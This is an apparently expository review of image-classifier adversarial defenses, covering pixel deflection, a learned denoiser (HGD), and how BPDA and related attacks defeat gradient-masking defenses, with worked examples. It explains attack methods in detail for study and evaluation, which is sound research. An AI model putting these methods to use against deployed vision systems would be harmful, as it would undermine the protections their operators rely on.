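Most attacks alter the whole image, while a classifier responds mainly to the part that contains the object. Prakash and colleagues therefore preferred to deflect background pixels, hoping to disturb the attack without damaging the object. An earlier defense had cropped the image around the object, but someone had to supply the object's coordinates, and cropping also removes useful evidence from the background, such as the sky behind an airplane.

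They located the object with a class activation map. The classifier's last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, or channels, each of which responds to certain visual patterns. If fₖ(x, y) is the response of channel k at position (x, y), and wₖᶜ is the weight of that channel in the score for class c, the map for class c is

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y)

The map is high where the image contains evidence for class c. Normally one would use the map of the class the network rates most likely, but under attack that class is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues found that attacks tend to leave the network's other leading guesses in place. In 38% of cases, the wrong label was the network's second choice for the clean image, often a close relative of the right one, such as African elephant for Indian elephant. Their robust activation map averages the maps of the top five classes,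 c₁ to c₅, halving the weight each time:

M̂(x, y) = Σᵢ M_cᵢ(x, y) / 2ⁱ

Pixel deflection divides the map by its largest value so that it runs from 0 to 1. The top class still contributes 16/31 of the total weight, so when the attack succeeds, just over half of the map's weight comes from a wrong class.

For each pixel it picks, the algorithm reads the map value v, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and deflects the pixel only if the number is larger than v. A pixel with v = 0.9 therefore has a 10% chance of deflection, and the pixel at the map's peak has none. (As written, the procedure counts 100 candidates, so it changes fewer than 100 pixels.)

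Prakash and colleagues object to the cropping defense because an attacker can put the whole perturbation on the object, where the crop preserves it. They add that their own method is not confined to one region because it is random. But an attacker who knew about the map could concentrate the perturbation where the map is high and deflections are rare.

It is also unclear how much the activation map helps. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) reports nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR10 with and without maps. Under FGSM, accuracy was 36.40% with maps and 36.35% without, and under an iterative attack it was 51.59% and 51.66%. The paper suggests that maps may help more on ImageNet, whose larger images have more background. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not include ImageNet.

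### Wavelet denoising

Deflection leaves stray pixels, which the second half of the method smooths. It first splits the image into brightness and color channels, as JPEG does. It then applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse structure and detail at several scales.

Prakash and colleagues used the simplest wavelet, db1, also called the Haar wavelet. Its transform computes an average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal) for every 2 by 2 block of values, then does the same to the averages. The differences of one kind at one scale form a subband. Differences are large at edges and textures and small in smooth areas. Random noise adds small differences everywhere, so shrinking the small ones should remove more noise than image content.

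Soft thresholding does this by moving every difference w toward zero by a threshold T:

w → sign(w) · max(|w| − T, 0)

After that, the method reverses the wavelet transform and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

The threshold comes from BayesShrink, a method that Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000) introduced in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*. It gives each subband its own threshold:

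T = σ² / σₓ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₓ that of the clean subband. The defender cannot observe σₓ, but can estimate its square by subtracting σ² from the variance of the noisy subband. Prakash and colleagues set σ to 0.04. A subband with an observed standard deviation of 0.2 gets a threshold of about 0.008 and hardly changes. If the observed standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is about 0.053, and most of the subband is removed.

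Chang and colleagues derived the formula for random Gaussian noise, and its error was within 5% of the lowest achievable in the cases they examined. That result does not carry over to adversarial perturbations, which are not random noise. Prakash and colleagues point out that deflected pixels add mostly fine-grained noise, while adversarial perturbations need not be fine-grained.

The alternative, hard thresholding, sets differences below T to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Prakash and colleagues report that, after deflection, accuracy on clean images was 98.9% with BayesShrink and 39.5% with hard thresholding. They explain that hard thresholding blurs the image too much, while soft thresholding avoids adding noise. Chang and colleagues give the related reason that hard thresholding has a jump at T, so two nearly equal differences on either side of T end up far apart, which leaves abrupt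 artifacts in the image.

These reasons probably don't explain a gap of 59 points. With the same threshold, hard and soft thresholding both remove the small wavelet differences, but soft thresholding also shrinks the large ones, so hard thresholding changes the differences less. The hard version probably used a much higher threshold, or differed in some other way. Its accuracy was also between 36% and 43% under every attack, about the same as with no attack, so the cleaning itself caused most of the loss in accuracy.

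A fairer comparison is with VisuShrink, which soft-thresholds using a single value, σ√(2 ln N), for an image of N pixels. For a 299-by-299 image that is about 4.8σ, and Chang and colleagues warn that it tends to smooth too much. Applied after deflection, VisuShrink kept 96.1% accuracy on clean images but only 63.8% under FGSM, where BayesShrink kept 81.5%.

### Results against six attacks

Prakash and colleagues drew 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and kept the 76% that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They had chosen pixel deflection's settings on a separate set of 300 images and used the same settings against every attack.

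FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also appeared in the earlier tests. The other two attacks are L-BFGS, which searches for the nearest misclassified image in Euclidean distance, and JSMA, which alters only the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's output. Size in this table is the normalized root-mean-square change, and the other figures are accuracies in percent. Because the defense is random, Prakash and colleagues also took a majority vote over ten runs.

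| Attack | No defense | One run | Vote of ten runs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 0.04 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 0.02 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 0.02 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 0.02 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0.03 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 0.05 |

These percentages are higher than those of Guo and colleagues partly because they exclude images that ResNet-50 misclassified before any attack. Over all 1,000 images, 98.0% would be roughly 74%, and 81.5% would be roughly 62%. The defense also worked on VGG-19 and Inception v3, where accuracy under FGSM after voting was 81.3% and 87.1%, respectively.

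As with rounding and JPEG, the defense did best against Carlini–Wagner and worst against FGSM. Larger perturbations also reduced accuracy more. When Prakash and colleagues increased the size of the FGSM attack to 0.12, accuracy after voting fell to 70.4%.

### Which part did the work

Prakash and colleagues also ran the two halves of the method separately, with JPEG for comparison:

| Attack | JPEG alone | Wavelets alone | Deflection alone | Deflection and wavelets |
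|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 49.1 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 49.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 67.8 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| JSMA | 91.6 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| L-BFGS | 71.8 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

Nearly all of the defense's benefit came from deflection. Averaged over the six attacks, accuracy was 64% with wavelets alone, 88% with deflection alone and 90% with both. The wavelet step also repaired some of the damage deflection did to clean images. Adding JPEG compression to both lowered accuracy under every attack.

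It is odd that deflection raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.0% to 79.7%, because the attack changes almost every pixel and deflection leaves about 99.9% of those changes in place. Even ten deflections followed by wavelet denoising gave 75.7%, while wavelet denoising alone gave 40.6%. The defense can't have been removing the perturbation. Smoothing changes far more of the image but helped less, which counts against the explanation that the attack images were so fragile that a few odd pixels could undo them. More deflections lowered accuracy under FGSM, to 71.7% with 1,000 and 69.1% with 10,000.

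*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports the effect in an independent test of the public pixel deflection code on 5,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Under FGSM with ε = 2, accuracy was 84.6% with the full method and 41.4% with wavelet denoising alone. Accuracy on clean images was 92.7%, lower than the 98.3% Prakash and colleagues had found.

### The attacks missing from the test

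Every attack in the original experiments was aimed at the undefended classifier, so the scores measure robustness against an attacker unaware of the defense, as in the gray-box tests of Guo and colleagues. Prakash and colleagues left out targeted attacks because they considered them harder to produce and easier to defend against.

"Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" also left out PGD, on the grounds that it works on small images but does not scale well to large ones. This reason is weak, because the iterative FGSM attack the paper did test takes the same kind of step as PGD, and each step of either attack needs one round of backpropagation. As the paper describes it, its version of iterative FGSM stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image near the boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the right answer. PGD would normally keep going after the label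 changes. Kannan and colleagues were already training on PGD images at ImageNet scale in early 2018, and that April Athalye and Carlini used PGD with BPDA to reduce pixel deflection's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

Even attackers who know nothing about pixel deflection can do much better than the original six attacks. The super-resolution paper includes a version of iterative FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. On ResNet-50 with ε = 16, pixel deflection had 91.2% accuracy against ordinary iterative FGSM and 57.0% against the version with random resizing. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, reduced accuracy to 29.5%. That was still far better than JPEG, at 0.4%, or quilting combined with total-variation minimization, at 1.1%.

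## The high-level representation guided denoiser in its first tests

Rounding, JPEG, total-variation minimization and pixel deflection use hand-written rules. Liao and colleagues trained a neural network to do the cleaning, using pairs of attacked and original images. Their first network learned to reproduce the original pixels but hardly protected the classifier. They then trained the same kind of network to restore the classifier's internal response to the original image. With their preferred version of this high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), the classifier's accuracy under the main test attacks stayed within about seven percentage points of its accuracy on ordinary images.

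### Learning from pixels

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already tried a trained denoiser on MNIST digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds it, to turn attacked digits back into the originals. It cut the classifiers' error rates on attacked digits from nearly 100% to between 2% and 9%.

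Gu and Rigazio then joined the autoencoder to the classifier and attacked the pair as a single network. These attacks needed changes 41% to 60% smaller than attacks on the classifier alone, so the autoencoder had made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. They suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about classification. Liao and colleagues cite this work as the first to use denoising autoencoders as a defense, but their own experiments don't include an attack on the denoiser and classifier joined together.

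Autoencoders work poorly on ImageNet photographs because their compressed code loses fine detail. When Liao and colleagues put one in front of Inception v3, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They therefore switched to a U-Net, a network with shortcuts through which fine detail can bypass the coarsest layers. The first half applies fourteen 3-by-3 convolutions and halves the resolution four times. The second half scales the result back up in four stages, and at each stage a shortcut also supplies the features that the first half computed at that resolution.

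Their denoising U-Net also doesn't draw the cleaned image from scratch. It estimates the attacker's perturbation, and the cleaning step subtracts the estimate. If x′ is the attacked image and D is the U-Net, the cleaned image is

g(x′) = x′ − D(x′)

The denoiser predicts a correction to the image, which is easier than rebuilding the whole photograph because an output of zero leaves the image unchanged. With the denoiser, accuracy on ordinary images was 75.3%, 1.4 points below that of the undefended network.

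Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to minimize the absolute difference between the cleaned and original pixels, ‖g(x′) − x‖₁, and called it a pixel guided denoiser. Averaged over two attacks, it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 20.0% at ε = 4 but lowered it slightly at ε = 16, from 14.4% to 13.8%. Their supplement lists the results for each attack separately. Pixel error here is the average absolute difference from the original image, and the iterative attack takes four steps.

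| Attack | Pixel error before cleaning | Pixel error after cleaning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 0.0209 | 0.0142 | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | 0.0146 | 0.0138 | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 0.0613 | 0.0159 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Iterative FGSM, ε = 16 | 0.0260 | 0.0168 | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Under FGSM at ε = 16, the denoiser removed 74% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell by two points. The poor result against the iterative attack at ε = 4 is easier to explain, because there the denoiser removed only about 5% of the error.

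Pixel error is a poor guide to accuracy. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-Net, but accuracy with the autoencoder was 51.4% at ε = 4 and 36.7% at ε = 16. Running the U-Net on ordinary images introduced an error of 0.0150, which lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The average error it left in images attacked at ε = 4 was slightly smaller, so that error must have lain in a more harmful direction.

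### Error amplification

To find out what happened to the remaining error, Liao and colleagues followed it through Inception v3. For a perturbed image xₚ and the original x, they compared the responses f_l at each layer l:

E_l(xₚ, x) = ‖f_l(xₚ) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

A value of 0.1 means the layer's response has changed by a tenth of its size. The paper reports the average of this measure over 30 images from the iterative attack at ε = 16, cleaned by the pixel guided denoiser. For comparison, it also reports the measure for the same attacked images without cleaning and for images with Gaussian noise.

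Cleaning considerably reduced the perturbation in the pixels, but the remainder grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the level for uncleaned attacked images and far above the level for noisy ones. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. Even small growth per layer compounds, so an error that grew by 20% at each layer would be about 13 times as large after 14 layers.

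Independent measurements support only part of this. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) trained two pixel-based denoisers on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images, and tracked the remaining perturbation through five classifiers. They also found that removing noise helped less than one might expect. In one test, a denoiser cut the mean squared pixel error from 6.0 to 2.7, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 45%, compared with 82% on unattacked images.

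Yoon and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between the responses to the original and cleaned images stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and jumped at the last layer. The angle between the responses grew steadily in three networks and rose and fell in the other two. Their curves are not directly comparable with those for Inception v3, because they divided the distance by the number of values in the layer, not by the size of the original response. The difference at the top of the network is large in both papers, but whether it builds up gradually seems to depend on the measure and the network.

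The pixel guided denoiser also simply underestimated the perturbation. When Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation it predicted against the true one, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.48, so the denoiser was subtracting roughly half of what it should. They report that doubling its output raised accuracy from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 75.3% to 73.7%. Doubling closed more than a third of the accuracy gap to their best-balanced HGD at ε = 4 and two-thirds of it at ε = 16. Underestimation was therefore a large part of the failure, and error amplification has to explain only the rest.

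### Learning from the classifier's response

HGD keeps the U-Net and changes the loss. Training now penalizes the difference between the classifier's responses to the cleaned image and to the original:

L = ‖f_l(g(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and backpropagation passes the error through the classifier to the denoiser. The more the classifier amplifies a pattern the denoiser leaves behind, the more that pattern adds to the loss, however small it looks in the pixels.

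Liao and colleagues trained three versions. The feature-guided denoiser compares responses at the highest convolutional layer, just before the network averages them and computes class scores. The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Features carry more detail, while logits are closer to the network's final classification. Training these two versions requires no image labels. The class-label-guided denoiser needs them because it minimizes the ordinary classification loss for the correct label instead of using a comparison with the original image.

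(The diagnosis outlived this particular defense. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes another denoiser meant to reduce error amplification. Its training images come from an attack that disrupts the classifier's internal features as much as possible, and the denoiser learns to restore those features.)

To make the training set, Liao and colleagues took 30 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked each one in seven ways. They ran FGSM on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-50 v2 separately. They also ran FGSM and iterative attacks of two, four and eight steps on all three networks together. For each image they drew ε at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 16. The set contained 210,000 images, all adversarial.

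### Accuracy under attack

The tests used 10,000 other images from the ImageNet validation set. Liao and colleagues made what they call the "white-box" set by running FGSM against Inception v3 and the four-step iterative attack against the three training networks together. They made the black-box set by running the same two attacks against Inception v4, which they had not used to make training images. The figures are percent accuracies averaged over the two attacks, with Inception v3 classifying each denoiser's output.

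| Defense | No attack | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Feature-guided HGD | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit-guided HGD | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Class-label-guided HGD | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
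| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

Changing the loss raised accuracy at ε = 4 from 20.0% to 75.2% with the same network design and training images. Liao and colleagues chose the logit-guided version as their default because it balanced accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Its lowest accuracy in this test was 64.1%, against the iterative attack on three networks at ε = 16.

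Both "white-box" attacks were also among the seven used for training. The test images were new, but the denoiser had already been trained on perturbations made by the same methods from the same networks. The black-box set is a somewhat better test of generalization because its perturbations came from a new source network, although their methods had also been used in training.

The class-label-guided denoiser did better on images attacked at ε = 4 (75.8%) than on ordinary ones (74.9%). Removing a perturbation can't explain that on its own, and Liao and colleagues don't say what does. One possible reason is label leaking, which they mention when they introduce FGSM. An attack that uses the true label leaves information about that label in the perturbation, and a denoiser trained with labels could learn to use it. Or the denoiser may have done worse on ordinary images because it was trained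 without any.

Liao and colleagues conclude that HGD beats ensemble adversarial training on every kind of attack. It did so on this test, but the margin varied in the supplement, where they attack five networks together and try the resulting images on both defenses. Under FGSM at ε = 16, the logit-guided denoiser kept 70.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 50.2%. Under an eight-step attack of the same size, the denoiser kept 59.4% and the adversarially trained network 59.3%.

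Another result in the supplement suggests that the attacks were weak. Liao and colleagues redirected the "white-box" attacks at the adversarially trained network itself, which kept 71.4% accuracy at ε = 4 and 61.7% at ε = 16. Its accuracy had been lower, at 69.8% and 58.0%, under the original attacks, which were aimed at ordinary networks. An attacker who has a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because the first can reuse the second's images. The redirected attacks must therefore have missed more damaging images.

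HGD carried over well to other networks and classes. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with the ResNet, with 71.7% against 72.9% on the "white-box" set at ε = 16. Another, trained on 750 classes, kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 4 and 65.7% at ε = 16 on images from the remaining 250. (The classifier behind it had learned all 1,000 classes, so only the denoiser was dealing with anything new.)

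HGD also placed first among 107 entries in the defense track of the NIPS 2017 competition, with a normalized score of 0.9532. Its entry combined four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. The score is an average over the attacks that other teams submitted without being able to query the defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) also reports each defense's lowest accuracy against any single attack. HGD's was 11.8%, while the 24th-place entry's was 53.6%.

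*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a harsher test of the 2017 winner, in which an image counted as correct only if the defense classified it correctly under every attack. The defense scored 13.4% against three of the competition's attackers and 0.04% against the five best. These scores aren't comparable to the 0.9532, but a defense can evidently do well on average and still misclassify nearly every image under at least one attack. None of these attackers had access to the denoiser.

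### A denoiser that adds noise

When Liao and colleagues compared the logit-guided HGD with the pixel-guided denoiser, they found that the images HGD cleaned were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. HGD's predicted perturbation followed the true one with a slope of 1.05, so on average it subtracted about the right amount. But individual predictions were scattered widely around that line, which added more noise than the subtraction removed.

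The loss permits this because many different images give nearly the same class scores. The logit-guided version has to match only 1,000 scores, while an image has well over 100,000 pixel values. Training steers the U-Net toward whichever of these images it can most easily produce, even if another looks more like the original.

Liao and colleagues infer that HGD works in two ways. It removes part of the attacker's perturbation, which explains the close relation between the predicted and true perturbations. It also adds a pattern of its own that pushes the classifier toward the right answer, so they call HGD an "anti-adversarial transformer". The evidence that HGD removes part of the perturbation is fairly direct, but the claim that it adds a helpful pattern is an interpretation of the extra noise. The high accuracy does show that this noise at least does little harm. At the top layer, the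 remaining perturbation was close to the level caused by random noise, even though more of it remained in the pixels.

If the second mechanism is real, HGD depends on the same sensitivity that attackers exploit. Small, well-chosen changes to an image can change the classifier's scores a lot, and the denoiser has learned to make helpful ones. An attacker who knows the denoiser can look for an input that makes it produce a harmful change instead. Gu and Rigazio's smaller attacks on the joined network suggest this worry is realistic, although their autoencoder learned from pixels alone.

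### Attacks that left out the denoiser

Liao and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker computes it on the target model, or on a group of networks that includes the target model. Their target model is the classifier f without the denoiser, so the attacker doesn't account for the denoiser when computing the attack.

The denoiser paper labels these attacks "white-box" in its main text and tables, but a footnote says they "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". Athalye and Carlini quote the footnote and object that many earlier defenses had already withstood oblivious attacks, so a potential user learns very little from another success.

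Liao and colleagues had a partial answer, since they considered white-box attacks unlikely in practice and cared more about black-box ones. But the black-box attackers in their experiments didn't take the denoiser into account either. An attacker without the defender's weights could still have trained a similar denoiser and attacked a substitute for the whole system. The 75.1% and 72.2% on the black-box set don't measure how well the defense would withstand such an attack.

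A stronger test of HGD was possible because the denoiser is differentiable. Liao and colleagues already backpropagated through the classifier and the denoiser during training to adjust the denoiser's weights. An attacker only has to continue the same calculation back to the image.

HGD soon failed two tests against attackers who took the denoiser into account, one in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) and one by Athalye and Carlini. In Athalye and Carlini's test, ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim, crediting HGD with "enhanced robustness against both white-box and black-box adversarial attacks".

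## How an attack approximates a missing gradient

The denoiser of Liao and colleagues has a usable derivative, but rounding, JPEG compression and image quilting do not, and random cleaning steps give different results on each run. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient in both cases. They replaced a missing derivative with that of a similar but smoother function, and averaged the gradient over many runs when the cleaning step was random.

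### Masked and obfuscated gradients

A model can lack useful gradients and still be easy to fool. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) called this condition gradient masking. One example it gave is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no gradient because it labels an image by finding the most similar training image. Earlier researchers had fooled such classifiers with images computed using a smoothed version of the classifier.

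The paper also tested defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a classifier's response near its training images. FGSM failed when computed directly on the distilled network for handwritten digits, but the network was still vulnerable to images made by running FGSM on a substitute network trained to copy its answers. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses the term "gradient masking" broadly, for any gradient that is too small, too noisy or wrongly directed to help an attacker, and gives a staircase function as one example.

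Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for a narrower case, in which the design of the defense makes masking unavoidable. They contrast this with networks that learn during training to have misleading gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | What is wrong with the gradient | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Missing or incorrect | Non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations | BPDA |
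| Stochastic | Different on every run | Random choices at test time | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | Close to zero, or enormous | A very long chain of computations | Reparameterization, or BPDA |

A shattered gradient can come from an operation that hardly changes the classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of rounding a network's class scores extremely finely. The scores stay practically the same, but every gradient becomes zero or undefined. The paper also describes a real defense that computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but has numerically unstable gradients. Removing that operation was enough to break the defense.

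Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense feeds the output of one network pass into the next many times. Over 50 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth each time falls to about 0.00001 of its original size, and one that grows by a fifth each time increases about 9,000-fold. Reparameterization avoids this problem by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without differentiating the cleaning step.

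Rounding and JPEG compression shatter the gradient, and cropping makes it stochastic. According to Athalye and colleagues, total-variation minimization and quilting do both. The trained denoiser neither shatters the gradient nor makes it stochastic.

The categories are imprecise. Athalye and colleagues also count a gradient as shattered when all the operations are differentiable but following the gradient does not maximize the loss overall. Classifying such a defense therefore depends on how attacks on it turn out as well as on how it works. The list may also be incomplete. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports masking caused by label smoothing (training on softened labels) and classes it as a new kind.

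### Treating the cleaning step as the identity

With a staircase as the cleaning step, the Jacobian J_g in the chain rule is zero, and so is the whole gradient. But a cleaning step is supposed to leave an ordinary image looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) therefore replaces J_g with the Jacobian of the function that returns its input unchanged, the identity matrix. This leaves

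∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

At each step, the attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to adjust the uncleaned image. The next step starts from this adjusted image.

Two functions with similar values can have very different slopes. The 3-bit staircase differs from the line g(x) = x by at most a fourteenth of the scale, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere, while the line's is 1. Substituting the line's slope for the staircase's makes sense only if the attacker cares about how the staircase changes over some distance rather than at a single point.

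Researchers had already used the same trick to train neural networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, call it the straight-through estimator and credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks containing units that output only 0 or 1. Such a threshold is flat except at a single jump, so backpropagation cannot adjust anything before it. Hinton proposed backpropagating through the threshold as though it were the identity.

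Bengio and colleagues call the estimator "clearly" biased. It has the right sign with a single layer of such units, but they could not guarantee this through several layers. It still gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, of the seven designs they compared on handwritten digits. *MuProp* (2015) also describes the estimator as biased but low in variance and good in practice, although its own unbiased method did better on some tasks. Athalye and colleagues applied the idea to attacks, using the estimated gradient to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed.

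### A quantizer with two pixels

For example, an image might have two pixels, with values 0.48 and 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale. The cleaning step rounds each to 3 bits with g(x) = round(7x)/7. The attacker wants to raise the score 2z₁ − 3z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the cleaned pixels.

The pixel values 7 × 0.48 = 3.36 and 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 round to 3 and 2, so the cleaned pixels are 3/7 and 2/7, and the score is 6/7 − 6/7 = 0. Neither pixel is at a point where the rounded value jumps, so the true gradient is (0, 0) and an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow.

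With the identity as a stand-in, the gradient is (2, −3). The attacker follows its signs, raising the first pixel and lowering the second by 0.01 at each step. The first step moves the pixels to (0.49, 0.29), which changes nothing after rounding. The second puts the first pixel at 0.50, exactly on a jump, and the third takes it past the jump to 0.51. The pixels are now (0.51, 0.27), and the cleaned pixels are 4/7 and 2/7. The score has risen to 8/7 − 6/7 = 2/7, or 0.286.

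The attacker adds each step to the uncleaned image, so changes too small to survive rounding on their own can add up. If the attacker had instead added the first two steps to the cleaned image and cleaned it again each time, rounding would have returned 3/7 + 0.01 to 3/7, and both steps would have been lost. Until a pixel crosses a jump, the cleaned image and the gradient stay the same, so the attack continues in the same direction.

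This result was partly luck. Without rounding, the same move would have raised the score by 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.15. The actual gain was almost twice that, even though the second pixel contributed nothing because its next jump down is at about 0.21. If the first pixel had started at 0.44, three steps would have gained nothing.

### Why the identity is right on average

Luck matters much less over many pixels. Each step of the staircase is 1/7 wide, except for the half-width steps at the two ends. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to lie anywhere within a full-width step. If the attacker raises it by 0.03, it has a 0.03 ÷ (1/7) = 0.21 probability of crossing into the next step, which raises its cleaned value by 1/7. The average change in the cleaned value is therefore 0.21 × 1/7 = 0.03, exactly the amount the attacker added.

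For any small move δ, the pixel likewise crosses a rounding threshold with probability 7δ and jumps by 1/7 when it does, so the average change is δ. The staircase therefore has an average slope of 1, the same as the identity. This is also why an attack can still work after 4-bit rounding, even though most pixels round to the same value as before.

Moving one pixel value by 0.03 changes the cleaned value by 0.03 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.058, about twice that, so the average predicts the change in a single value poorly. A full image has 150,528 values. If their positions within the steps are independent and they all have equal weight in the score, the standard deviation of the total change is only about 0.5% of its average.

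Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the old gradient may no longer apply after a pixel jumps by a seventh of the scale. The attacker therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at the new cleaned image after each one. Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right.

A rough gradient is enough because the attacker can change so many pixel values. Suppose all the gradient's entries are the same size and the approximation gets the sign right for only 60% of them. The attack gains on 60% of the pixel values and loses on 40%, leaving a fifth of the effect of the exact gradient. Over 150,000 values, that may still be more than enough to change the label. Errors in the gradient's overall size don't affect an attack that uses only its sign.

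The identity approximates some cleaning steps better than others. Pixel deflection leaves nearly every pixel unchanged, so the identity is almost exact before the smoothing stage. The errors come from the few pixels replaced with a neighbor's color, because their gradient should go to that neighbor. In total-variation minimization, each random mask removes the influence of about half the values, and each remaining value also affects nearby pixels. Averaged over many masks, the result should resemble a blurred copy of the input, so the identity puts the gradient in the right place but ignores the blur.

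JPEG compression fits the averaging argument less well, because rounding usually removes small changes to fine patterns. Using the identity as the gradient therefore overstates how much changing these patterns helps the attacker, and probably wastes part of the perturbation on them. The weights on coarser patterns vary much more from block to block, so their average slope should be close to 1. Quilting's output doesn't change until a different patch becomes the best match, but the chosen patches resemble the parts of the image they replace, so the output still roughly follows the input over larger changes.

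### Other stand-ins

The full version of BPDA works for any troublesome operation, whether in the cleaning step or inside the network, and the stand-in can be any differentiable function that resembles it. If h is the stand-in for a cleaning step g, the approximation is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

Choosing h(x) = x gives the simpler version again.

Thermometer encoding, a defense proposed for CIFAR10, needs a different stand-in because its output doesn't look like an image. It replaces each pixel value x with l zeros and ones, where entry k is

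τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

which is zero until x reaches k/l and then rises with a slope of 1. They write that rounding τ̂ down gives back τ, but it has to be rounded up. The entries of τ̂ for 0.66 are 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by zeros. Rounding down would turn all of them into zeros, while rounding up gives the correct six ones. The slip does not affect the attack, which uses only the slopes.

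For a pixel at 0.66, this stand-in adds up the classifier's gradients for the six entries that are on and ignores the four that are off, including the seventh, which would be the next to turn on if the pixel got brighter. Even so, the attack cut accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation allowed in the defense paper's own attack.

BPDA can also help when a gradient exists but is impractical to compute. PixelDefend, another defense for CIFAR10, cleans images by repeatedly running a generative model, which makes the gradient vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate it instead. Newer purification methods use diffusion models, which clean an image in many small denoising steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still attacks them with the identity as the stand-in, on the grounds that exact backpropagation takes too much time and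 memory.

### Why the real cleaning step stays in the forward pass

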